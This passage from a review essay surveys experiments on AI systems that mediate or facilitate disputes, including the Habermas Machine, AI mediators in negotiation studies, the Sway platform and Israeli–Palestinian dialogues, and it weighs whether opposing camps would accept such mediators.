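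In the survey of anonymous answers, reputation could not affect the ratings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instead varied what people had heard about ChatGPT, while giving it the same instructions throughout.

Their 2,144 American participants all believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT in three rounds of messages. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could, without making anything up. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

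- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read a notice of undirected bias. It warned that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, without saying in which direction, and advised people to treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about left-leaning media and universities, and Democrats about cable news, X and conservative websites.
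- The last group read the same warning plus some facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign and saw him pictured with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, by 0.93 among people who read the shorter partisan warning, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The stronger warning therefore removed 28% of ChatGPT's persuasive effect. The share of people who gave up their belief entirely or switched to the economists' view dropped from 34.4% in the control group to 22.1%.

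The facts about Altman added little to the effect of the warning about training data. The notice that mentioned possible bias without naming a side made no detectable difference, although the margin of error allows for a loss of about 0.2 points. Admitting that a system may have flaws therefore seems to do little harm, while naming the side it favours does considerable harm to its standing with people on the other side. A developer who knows that a mediator's model leans left must choose between the vague notice, which is safer, and the specific one, which is more honest.

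Republicans in the control group were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Either partisan warning raised this suspicion in both parties and left no reliable difference between them. All the facts about Altman were true, so the same company could plausibly look Democratic to one group and Republican to another within a few minutes. The effect did not depend on how strongly people identified with their party, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they had trusted AI beforehand.

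DiGiuseppe and Robison then used another AI model to compare the transcripts in pairs. They expected that people might lose interest and write less, dismiss what ChatGPT told them, or argue back. They found little sign of the first two reactions. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more than the control group and were more argumentative.

For a mediator, this reaction would be less damaging than silence, because a villager who argues with the system is still taking part, and the system can use her objections. But the warned participants were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which matters because mediation usually takes more than one session.

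Westwood, Grimmer and Hall varied the content and hid who had written it, and readers of both parties noticed the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison kept ChatGPT's instructions the same but varied its reputation, and people responded differently depending on that reputation. So content and reputation both matter, and balanced drafts will not protect a mediator from a campaign that portrays it as a tool of the other side. These studies don't show which matters more, because one measured perceived slant and the other measured persuasion. Content also wasn't fully constant in the second study, because ChatGPT was responding to what people said, and those who argued more will have received somewhat different replies.

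Neither study involved a mediator. The survey readers were not in a dispute with anyone, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's ChatGPT openly tried to change people's minds. A mediator that asks both camps what they want gives them less to resist. But people in a dispute would have more reason to check whether it secretly favours the other side, and it would need their consent to continue, unlike a 20-minute survey.

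### Partisan trust in AI companies

The reputations of AI companies have started to split along party lines. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in the United States, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios (2026) reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026 and had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats in the same poll said they had come to see AI more positively over the past year.

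Readers and testers have repeatedly found OpenAI's models among the most left-leaning, yet Republicans think better of the company than Democrats do. A poll about reputation covers much more than political balance, and Democrats may be reacting to the industry's closeness to the Trump administration. Still, if an OpenAI model mediated between American partisans, Democrats might be more reluctant to start the mediation, and Republicans more likely to object to the draft.

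This kind of split isn't inevitable. Axios reported that Anthropic had a partisan gap of only one point and ranked 15th overall, compared with 68th for OpenAI. The poll came a few months after the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. But 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the poll, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

Democrats and Republicans trust AI chatbots in general about equally for political information. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans, in which 12% trusted chatbots for this purpose most of the time or nearly always. The share was about one in ten among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Overall, 37% trusted newspapers, television and radio, but this included more than half of Democrats and only about a quarter of Republicans.

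An AI mediator would thus start without the partisan divide in trust that journalists and broadcasters face, but with very little trust from either side. More than half of Americans said they almost never trusted chatbots for political information. People may be more willing to let a chatbot help with a quarrel than to believe what it tells them about politics, though the survey did not cover that.

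## Experiments with an AI that writes a group's common statement

Unlike the texts people judged in most of the experiments described so far, a mediator's draft is about its readers' own views, so they can check whether it includes what they said. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of such drafts, a set of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The drafts came from the Habermas Machine, which the researchers built at Google DeepMind. It uses caucus mediation, in which the mediator hears each party in private before proposing a text, so the participants never talk to one another.

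### How the system produces a statement

A group usually has five members, and one question takes them about 15 minutes.

1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. From these opinions, a language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, much smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
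4. A simulated election combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system goes through this process four times, according to an online explainer called *Habermas Machine*, so the group gets four statements to read.
5. The members rate and rank the four statements, and a real election under the same rules picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members rank those too.
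7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues trained the larger one on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the smaller one on how earlier participants had ranked statements. The smaller model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model with no special training for the task. Today's models are much stronger, so the result might be different now.

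The explainer follows one group through a session on compulsory voting. The winning statement leaned against it and suggested that the government find other ways to raise turnout, an idea none of the five had proposed. Four of them ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had dropped out by the time the others were writing critiques. Agreement among four out of five is a good result for an opinion exercise, but a mediator between two camps needs the dissenter's support too.

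### Why similar drafts must not split the vote

Among 16 candidates, several will often be nearly the same, and an ordinary vote would put them at a disadvantage by splitting their support. For example, three of five residents of Engelen might accept a shelter with 25 places, while the other two want no shelter at all. The system might write three slightly different versions of the 25-place compromise and one statement that rejects the shelter.

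| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 places (a) | 25 places (b) | 25 places (c) | No shelter |
| 2 | 25 places (b) | 25 places (a) | 25 places (c) | No shelter |
| 3 | 25 places (c) | 25 places (a) | 25 places (b) | No shelter |
| 4 | No shelter | 25 places (a) | 25 places (b) | 25 places (c) |
| 5 | No shelter | 25 places (b) | 25 places (a) | 25 places (c) |

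If only first choices counted, "no shelter" would win with two votes, while each version of the compromise would get one, even though three of the five residents rank "no shelter" last. If the system had written only one version of the compromise, that version would have won by three votes to two.

The Habermas Machine avoids this by using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Every version of the compromise beats "no shelter" by three to two. Version (a) also beats (b) by three to two and (c) by four to one, so it wins. When no draft beats all the others, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory.

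This protection is complete only when everyone ranks the similar drafts next to each other, as the five residents do. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that near-copies can still affect the result if some people rank another draft between them.

### The AI against lay mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one person in each group the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly and thought they were better argued. The AI's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words compared with 105, and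 participants tended to favour longer statements. However, the AI's statements still got more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

The 56% also combines the two sides' choices. If 71% of participants were in the majority on their question and chose the AI's statement 64% of the time, and the minority chose it 36% of the time, the total would still be 56%.

The detailed results support narrower claims about fairness than those in the article's abstract and the one-page summary published with it. According to the summary, outside judges gave the AI's statements higher ratings for "perceived fairness". In the abstract, Tessler and colleagues write that participants rated them as more "unbiased". The researchers asked 155 people who had not been in the groups to rate statements on nine qualities. These judges found the AI's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical,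 and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in whether a statement was a fair summary, whether it included the minority's view, or whether it was polarizing.

The judges did find the AI's statements less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. This could help a mediator, but people may see no bias in an author and still find the text lopsided, as with the AI byline on the gun-regulation article. The human mediators were also ordinary participants with little practice at keeping their own opinions out of a text, so a professional might have done better.

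Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm generated the group statements, but they do not report whether people in this comparison knew, or could guess, which of the two statements the human wrote. If participants could tell, the 56% reflects their feelings about AI as well as the quality of the writing. Judging by the label experiments, those feelings could have raised or lowered the figure.

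The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method, and so see it as more objective than it is. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, suggests in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that researchers test whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from an AI rather than a human mediator. That experiment would show how much of the AI's lead came from its writing.

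### Critiques and changed minds

The critiques seem to have improved the statements. In three sets of groups, totalling 1,692 participants, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 68%, 64% and 66% of choices. To test whether people liked the revisions simply because they had put work into them, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements, and participants ranked those statements higher than the others. Research on procedural justice suggests that people value having a say even when it changes nothing, and here their critiques also led to a text they liked better.

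The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. If 80% agree that taxes are too high and 20% disagree, the score is 60. After people used the Habermas Machine, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, the score rises by 40 points when one person moves from the smaller side to the larger, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one such move for every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, counting only rounds in which all five members were present before and after, which excludes the round on compulsory voting.

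In another experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not change. Reading the other side's opinions was evidently not enough to bring people closer, though a text that combined their views did so slightly. That text may not have to come from an AI. *Habermas Machine* reports that the AI and the human mediators increased agreement by about the same amount, and an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The AI's clearer advantage is speed, since it writes in seconds what took people several minutes.

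However, a mediator doesn't have to change anyone's mind. A villager can endorse a compromise while still thinking the shelter is a mistake. Something like this seems to have happened often in the experiments. In 60.3% of cases, participants said their view had not changed, and in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. These figures add up to more than 100%, so people gave both answers in at least a quarter of cases.

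### How much weight the minority gets

To see whose views ended up in the statements, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into a list of numbers. This let them place each opinion and group statement on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question. If the minority's opinions were at 0 and the majority's at 10, a statement at 7.1 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave it a weight of 0.29. Its weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, which would move the statement in the example from 7.1 to 6.4. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, the minority then objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

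If fairness means giving each person equal weight, the first statement is exactly fair and the revised one gives the minority more than its share. Both statements favour the majority if fairness means giving the two camps equal weight.

The measure is also rough, since a text's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions. The measure shows which way a statement leans, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons. People still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

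An average weight of 0.36 does not protect the minority in every group. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is a poor way to find common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and slightly more than half of them prefer the insult, the insult wins. This happens because the method protects against vote-splitting, which makes the number of neutral statements irrelevant.

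Chooi and colleagues propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. If 30% of a group all prefer 70% of the possible statements to a particular one, that statement cannot win. A larger minority could block a statement by agreeing on fewer alternatives. In their tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a minority had strong grounds to block. But ChatGPT generated the statements and the preferences, so the tests don't show whether real disputants would be more willing to accept a system with a veto. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) instead searches for the wording that best suits the least satisfied member, as estimated by a language model.

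Minorities may fare worse in large groups. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and had several language models summarize them. Every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view than at representing everyone else. Tessler and colleagues think their method could in theory work for hundreds of people, but they tested it only on groups of up to five.

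### From test groups to hostile camps

The participants in these experiments were mostly strangers recruited online, not members of opposed camps. In almost a quarter of the rounds in the three main sets of groups, they did not disagree at the start. The researchers also cut the 10,000 questions generated by a language model to about 5,500, removing any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. They might have removed a question about a dispute as heated as the one over the shelter in Engelen, where there were swastikas on people's houses.

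The outcome had no consequences either, and the researchers paid everyone to take part. So the experiments measured endorsement, but they show little about whether hostile groups would agree to mediation and nothing about whether they would abide by the result.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, the participants discussed nine issues, including Brexit and asylum. Endorsement of the group statements was about as high as before, and agreement rose again, but views on Brexit did not change. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler said at a public event in February 2025 that the system had left deeply entrenched issues largely unaffected. Leavers and Remainers could still endorse a common statement, but they would disagree just as deeply afterwards.

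The share of participants who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opponents of the shelter in Engelen who heard this might well conclude that the system steers people. Opinion shifted on five of the nine issues, and four of the shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left: fewer prisoners, easier asylum, a higher minimum wage and net-zero emissions. The fifth was towards encouraging national pride.

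Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups tended to move in the direction the AI's statements leaned, and found no reliable link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the assembly had no comparison group that discussed the same issues without the AI, so it is hard to say what caused the shifts. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that even an undeserved reputation for favouring one side could reduce a mediator's support on the other side.

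### Objections and replies

Sætra's main objection is that people who write alone to a machine are not deliberating at all. He thinks people come to understand each other's values through the friction of a real discussion, and he criticizes Tessler and colleagues for not measuring trust, empathy or respect between participants. This objection is especially strong in a village, where the two camps will keep meeting each other whatever the statement says. At the 2025 event, Tessler conceded that the method is "minimally deliberative" and loses emotional cues and personal bonds, and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion.

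Other critics question the goal of agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system's design overvalues agreement and reduces people to privately producing and rating opinions on questions the developers have approved. Tessler and colleagues named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their account, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe replies that Habermas never argued for steering deliberation towards consensus.

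Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They write that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". In Engelen, such a statement might record that both camps want the threats to stop but still disagree about the shelter. Both camps might be able to sign it, even though it would not settle the dispute.

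Palomo Hernández also asks why Google would care about deliberation, and suggests that a socially useful AI makes the public less worried about the technology and less eager to regulate it. This argument about Google's motive does not show that the statements are slanted, but a side that already distrusts large technology companies could use it as a reason to refuse the system.

Organized groups may also exaggerate their views to pull the statement toward their side. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to overlook that politics involves organized factions competing for power. In the earlier example, the minority's opinions were at 0, the majority's at 10 and the revised statement at 6.4. If the minority agreed to write as though its position were –5, and kept its weight of 0.36, the statement would move to 4.6. If the majority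 exaggerated in return, the statement would be a compromise between positions that nobody holds.

The simulated election gives every participant an equal vote, but Spang and Coeckelbergh argue in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes* that the system should reflect how much each person stands to gain or lose. Somebody who lives opposite the old police station in Engelen has more at stake than somebody on the far side of the village. The young asylum seekers have more at stake than either, but they would probably not be in the group. Giving some people extra weight, however, requires deciding whose stakes are greater, and the camps would probably fight over that too.

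Tessler and colleagues returned to these problems in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They suggest letting participants see and correct the system's predictions of how they will rank the statements. They also suggest that a human mediator could edit the system's drafts before anyone else reads them. They acknowledge that the method assumes people give their opinions sincerely, and that it is still unclear whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

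### Sending an AI to deliberate

A newer system reduces the effort of taking part. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Michiel Bakker, who helped build the Habermas Machine, co-authored the paper. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion for the user, propose group statements and rank other agents' statements. A weekly email shows the user something the agent has done, and the user can correct it. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

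This could help with two of the steps in acceptance, since villagers who would never sit through an evening of mediation might still let an agent attend. But the agents' opinions resembled one another more than they should have. Average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.75 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.65 for those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is tentative. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in one discussion began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect the model's own view of a topic may have been replacing the user's. A mediator working from such opinions could report an agreement among the agents that their users don't share.

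Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had AI judges rate the results from ten deliberations. No method was best both at representing the agents' opinions and at giving a policymaker something to act on. For example, both camps in Engelen might endorse a statement that everyone deserves to feel safe, but the council could not use it to decide how many beds to put in the police station.

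## Experiments with AI that intervenes while two people argue

The Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart, so they cannot insult each other. An AI that joins a live argument must decide within seconds whether to step in, and the person it interrupts may think it favours the other side.

### A mediator between Jewish and Arab students

The experiment closest to a polarized dispute, *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2019), predates ChatGPT. It paired 48 Israeli Jews with 48 Israeli Arabs, all students at the University of Haifa. Each pair made a comic strip together about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The partners sat in separate rooms and took turns adding pictures and lines of text from a library of 157, which appeared in Hebrew on one screen and in Arabic on the other. A mediator watched and sent messages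 that both partners could see. The mediator was a program for half the pairs and a human team for the rest. The team included two doctoral students with years of experience guiding Jewish–Arab groups.

Because the program did not understand language, three experts had scored every line in advance for its effect on each side: –1 if it would escalate the conflict, +1 if it would calm it and 0 if neither. The program then adjusted the score for context with the formula v = s – 0.65 × tanh(e), where s is the line's own score, e is the current level of the picture and v is the line's effect on that level. A hostile line in a neutral picture (e = 0) therefore counted as –1. In a picture already at –1, it counted as only about –0.5, while a conciliatory line counted as about +1.5.

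These levels determined which prepared question the program used. If the partners had avoided the conflict for the first four turns, it prompted them for lines that reflected their own views, because the researchers wanted them to express their disagreement before any compromise. Later it prompted them for ideas about a resolution. It also encouraged the quieter partner whenever the other had made more than 66% of the contributions.

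Afterwards the students rated the mediator from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much").

| Question | Program | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Was it more likely to favour the other participant? | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Did it guide you to build a balanced story? | 3.58 | 3.78 |
| Did you trust it? | 4.44 | 5.15 |

Among these ratings, only the difference in trust was reliable. The students rated the program and the human team equally fair, perhaps partly because the doctoral students on the team had also helped write the program's questions.

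The researchers did not tell the students whether the mediator was human or a program, so an AI label can't explain the gap in trust. Of the 48 students who had the program, 36 thought it was a person, compared with 42 of the 48 who had the human team. What they believed made no difference to their attitudes or satisfaction, but this is a weak test because only 18 suspected a computer. Zancanaro and colleagues suggest that the human team's messages sounded more natural. A mediator labeled as an AI might do worse, since people in the label study of AI facilitators rated the same messages as less warm and competent when they were labeled as AI.

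The researchers do not report the mediator's ratings separately for Jews and Arabs, but the overall averages limit how far apart the two groups could have been. The groups were about the same size and nobody could answer below 1, so neither group's average on favouritism can have been much above 1.8. Both sides, then, thought the mediator was fair to them. The trust rating is less informative, because an average of 4.44 could come from 6.0 on one side and 2.9 on the other.

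Anger towards the other group fell after the sessions, mostly among the Jewish students, while willingness to learn about the other side rose, mostly among the Arab students. Willingness to compromise did not change. Every pair had a mediator, so the mediator's contribution is hard to determine. In pilot sessions without a mediator, pairs gave up before producing a story.

Zancanaro and colleagues built the program partly because a human mediator's ethnicity can make one side suspicious. But their human mediators also worked remotely by text, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the program avoids this suspicion.

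### An AI mediator in a purchase dispute

Language models can write their own messages and propose terms. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people in the United States played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Participants had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

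The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5. After each message, the smaller version rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and if the rating was above seven, the larger version wrote the intervention. Both the AI and the human mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, information that real disputants often hide.

Another model scored the emotions in the sellers' messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them, and positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed reliably after a human mediator's messages. The scoring is questionable because the model's scores for fear and sadness, which were part of the negative total, hardly agreed with people's own ratings. Its scores for anger agreed moderately (a correlation of 0.58).

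Hale and Gratch also examined joint gains, the extra value two sides can create by trading what they care about less for what they care about more. The buyer gave 57 of 100 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping the bad review online. A seller might give 20 points to avoiding the refund and 50 to getting the review removed. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, they gain 57 and 50 points, or 107 together, compared with 34 if there is no refund and the review stays online.

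The more the two sides' priorities differed, the more points sellers won with the AI mediator compared with a human one. The joint total showed the same pattern, but it fell just short of statistical significance. One likely reason is that the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one dispute, the AI offered a choice between two packages. In one package, the buyer would make a short apology in exchange for store credit and the removal of the seller's review. A human mediator only told the parties that both would have to compromise.

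Better proposals did not clearly produce more agreements. Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The buyer in every dispute was also an AI, GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show whether people on both sides would accept the mediator. A language model may also respond to another model's proposals more calmly than an angry customer would. The disputes weren't political either, and a seller who gives a refund loses some money but doesn't risk losing friends, as a villager in Engelen might by accepting a compromise.

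Hale and Gratch do not report what the sellers thought of the mediator. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, an earlier study by Hale, Kim and colleagues, includes ratings, but from onlookers. In its first part, 106 people compared an AI's intervention in a recorded dispute with an untrained person's, without knowing which was which. Of these, 71 preferred the AI's intervention and 35 preferred the person's.

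In the second part, untrained human mediators joined 98 live disputes between a buyer and a seller. The mediators rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did. The researchers then worked out when an AI would have intervened, though it didn't mediate any of the disputes. Talks collapsed in 11% of the disputes where the mediator's timing was most like the AI's, and in 29% of the rest. This may partly reflect how difficult the disputes were, since in an easy one both the mediator and the AI would stay quiet and the parties would settle anyway. However, among disputes where the mediator intervened, talks also collapsed less often when the mediator and the AI had the same reasons for intervening.

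Other tests are less encouraging. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) describes a live experiment in which AI facilitators used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The facilitators adapted their guidance to the participants but could not by themselves make them more cooperative or respectful. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) tested AI mediators on Reddit quarrels with simulated users, so the test cannot show whether real opponents would tolerate the mediator.

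### Rewriting messages about gun control

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment that recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. In some pairs, one partner got help from GPT-3, an early language model. At every other turn, GPT-3 offered that person three new versions of the message they had just written. One restated the opponent's point, another acknowledged that the opponent's view was legitimate, and the third was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

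People accepted about two-thirds of the AI's 2,742 suggestions. Their partners benefited most, rating the conversation about 4 points higher on a 100-point measure of how understood and respected they felt. Partners also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views and hear them out, or about 6 points in conversations that ran to their full length. The people who used the suggestions did not rate the conversation higher, but they too became more willing to listen to opponents.

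If the shelter's supporters in Engelen used a rewriter and its opponents did not, the opponents might feel better understood while the supporters noticed little improvement. Giving it to both sides would be fairer. How the partners react may also depend on whether they believe a person wrote the courteous words, since people tend to feel less heard when they think an AI has replied.

The assistant did not change anyone's views on gun policy more than an ordinary conversation did. Ethan Busby, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that this was intentional, because the team wanted to improve people's experience of disagreement. This helps a mediator, because neither side has grounds to accuse it of converting its members. But when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no trace of the assistant's other effects.

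Only 44% of participants were in conversations that lasted the intended length. People without the assistant also left early, and the researchers' checks suggested that the assistant did not cause the departures. Argyle and colleagues do not say which side left more often. Researchers would have to record who left first, because each departure ends the conversation for one person on each side, so counting the remaining participants would not show who chose to leave.

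The assistant also had an easier task than stopping a fight. It offered suggestions from the start, whatever the tone of the message. Christopher Bail, another of the researchers, explains in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* that the team did not design it to rescue people who were already arguing. In Engelen, the threats and swastikas came before anyone could have offered a tool to rewrite messages.

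A later experiment supports the idea that wording matters, though it did not repeat the gun-control trial. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary political messages and studied how people in the United States and Britain replied. Good reasons, a respectful tone and a willingness to compromise together made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely. These features also made people more open to other viewpoints, but again did not change their political attitudes. The quality of the replies did not depend on whether the message was partisan.

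### AI facilitation between students who disagree

The largest body of live evidence comes from Sway, a chat platform that pairs students who hold opposing views on topics such as abortion, immigration and gun laws. Its creators, Cullen and DiBella, explain in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that an AI called Guide joins every conversation to ask challenging questions, point out hidden assumptions and calm tense moments. Sway also suggests a new wording when a student writes something unconstructive. Students can dismiss the suggestion, but Guide then intervenes.

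Heterodox Academy, which supports the Sway platform, reports in *Sway* (2026) that more than 11,000 students have used it. In a survey of over 3,500 students, 87% agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect and 3% disagreed. Sway usually pairs opponents, so the two sides should be about equal in size. If they answered the survey equally often, at least 74% of respondents on each side agreed and no more than about 6% disagreed. This is good evidence that both sides saw Guide as neutral, at least among students who answered.

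Heterodox Academy does not report how many students dropped out of conversations, and instructors often assign the chats as coursework. A student who completes an assignment with Guide has not necessarily accepted it the way a villager would have to.

Over 600 Americans of varied political views also read real Sway transcripts. On average, they perceived no bias in either direction, but they did notice bias when the researchers had added it deliberately, which suggests they were paying attention. However, the average could also be zero if left-wing readers saw a slight lean to the right and right-wing readers saw an equal lean to the left, as the hostile media effect would predict.

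Unlike the gun-control assistant, Sway seems to change opinions. Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that partners' opinions moved about 1.5 points closer together on a seven-point scale, and its later figures show that 56% of students who began at an extreme ended with a more moderate view. The conversation probably didn't cause all of this change. A student who starts at 7 can only stay there or move down, so even careless answers the second time would look like moderation. A comparison group that answered twice without chatting would show how much of the change to discount, but Heterodox Academy does not mention one.

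Some objections to Sway have little to do with how Guide behaves. The Verge's *Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions* reports that Cullen has publicly linked part of the platform's funding and research to the US intelligence community. Joseph Howley, a classics professor at Columbia, complained to The Verge that universities were treating dissent as a problem to solve. A student protester who shares these suspicions may refuse to start, and so would be missing from the 87%.

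Some people may refuse an AI mediator because it is even-handed. In a comment on Cullen and DiBella's article, Patrick Lin asked whether such an AI would treat every position as legitimate, including the claim that some group of people is subhuman. Some supporters of the shelter in Engelen might reject a facilitator for giving a hostile view of asylum seekers the same respect as their own.

### Performing well and being chosen again

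One or both sides may decline to use a mediator again, even if it gets better deals. Suppose 100 pairs of neighbours in Engelen, each with one supporter and one opponent of the shelter, have tried two mediators and now face a new quarrel.

| | Supporters willing to use it again | Opponents willing to use it again | Pairs in which both are willing | Share of those disputes it settles | Disputes settled |
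|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator A | 90% | 30% | 27 | 70% | about 19 |
| Mediator B | 70% | 70% | 49 | 50% | about 25 |

Mediator A is better at settling disputes, but mediator B settles more of them because it gets more chances. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that one neighbour's willingness does not depend on the other's.

Hale and Gratch measured performance in terms of emotions, points and agreements. Their sellers could walk away, but doing so ended both the talks and the mediation, so we can't tell whether sellers who left were rejecting the mediator or the buyer. Zancanaro et al. and Heterodox Academy came closer to measuring whether people accept a mediator by asking participants about fairness or trust, but people may find a mediator fair and still prefer to manage without one.

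The gun-control trial did record a free choice, because people could ignore the assistant every time. But only one partner in each pair had that choice, and it applied to a single message, not to whether the assistant would join the next conversation. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on group decisions without political camps, let participants call on an AI facilitator by typing its name. In a dispute like the one in Engelen, researchers could count how often each camp called on the mediator, then let the camps decide together whether to invite it back.

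## AI-assisted dialogue in real conflicts and on public platforms

Most people in these experiments risked little by cooperating with an AI. In a real conflict, people can lose friends or put themselves in danger by talking to the other side, so their willingness to take part is stronger evidence that they accept the AI. But the organisers of real dialogues choose whom to invite, and they rarely have a comparison group.

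### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024

The best-documented case took place during the war in Gaza. Between April and July 2024, the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society groups, ran a series of online dialogues together with the technology company Remesh and several academics. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the process worked. It is the organisers' own account, since Konya works for Remesh and another author works for ALLMEP.

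The organisers thought there was too little trust to begin with a joint session, so they held separate rounds for Israeli Jews, for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and for Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the other groups. Each group listed its red lines, meaning what it would not do and what it would not accept from the other side. Some of these matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk about deporting Palestinians.

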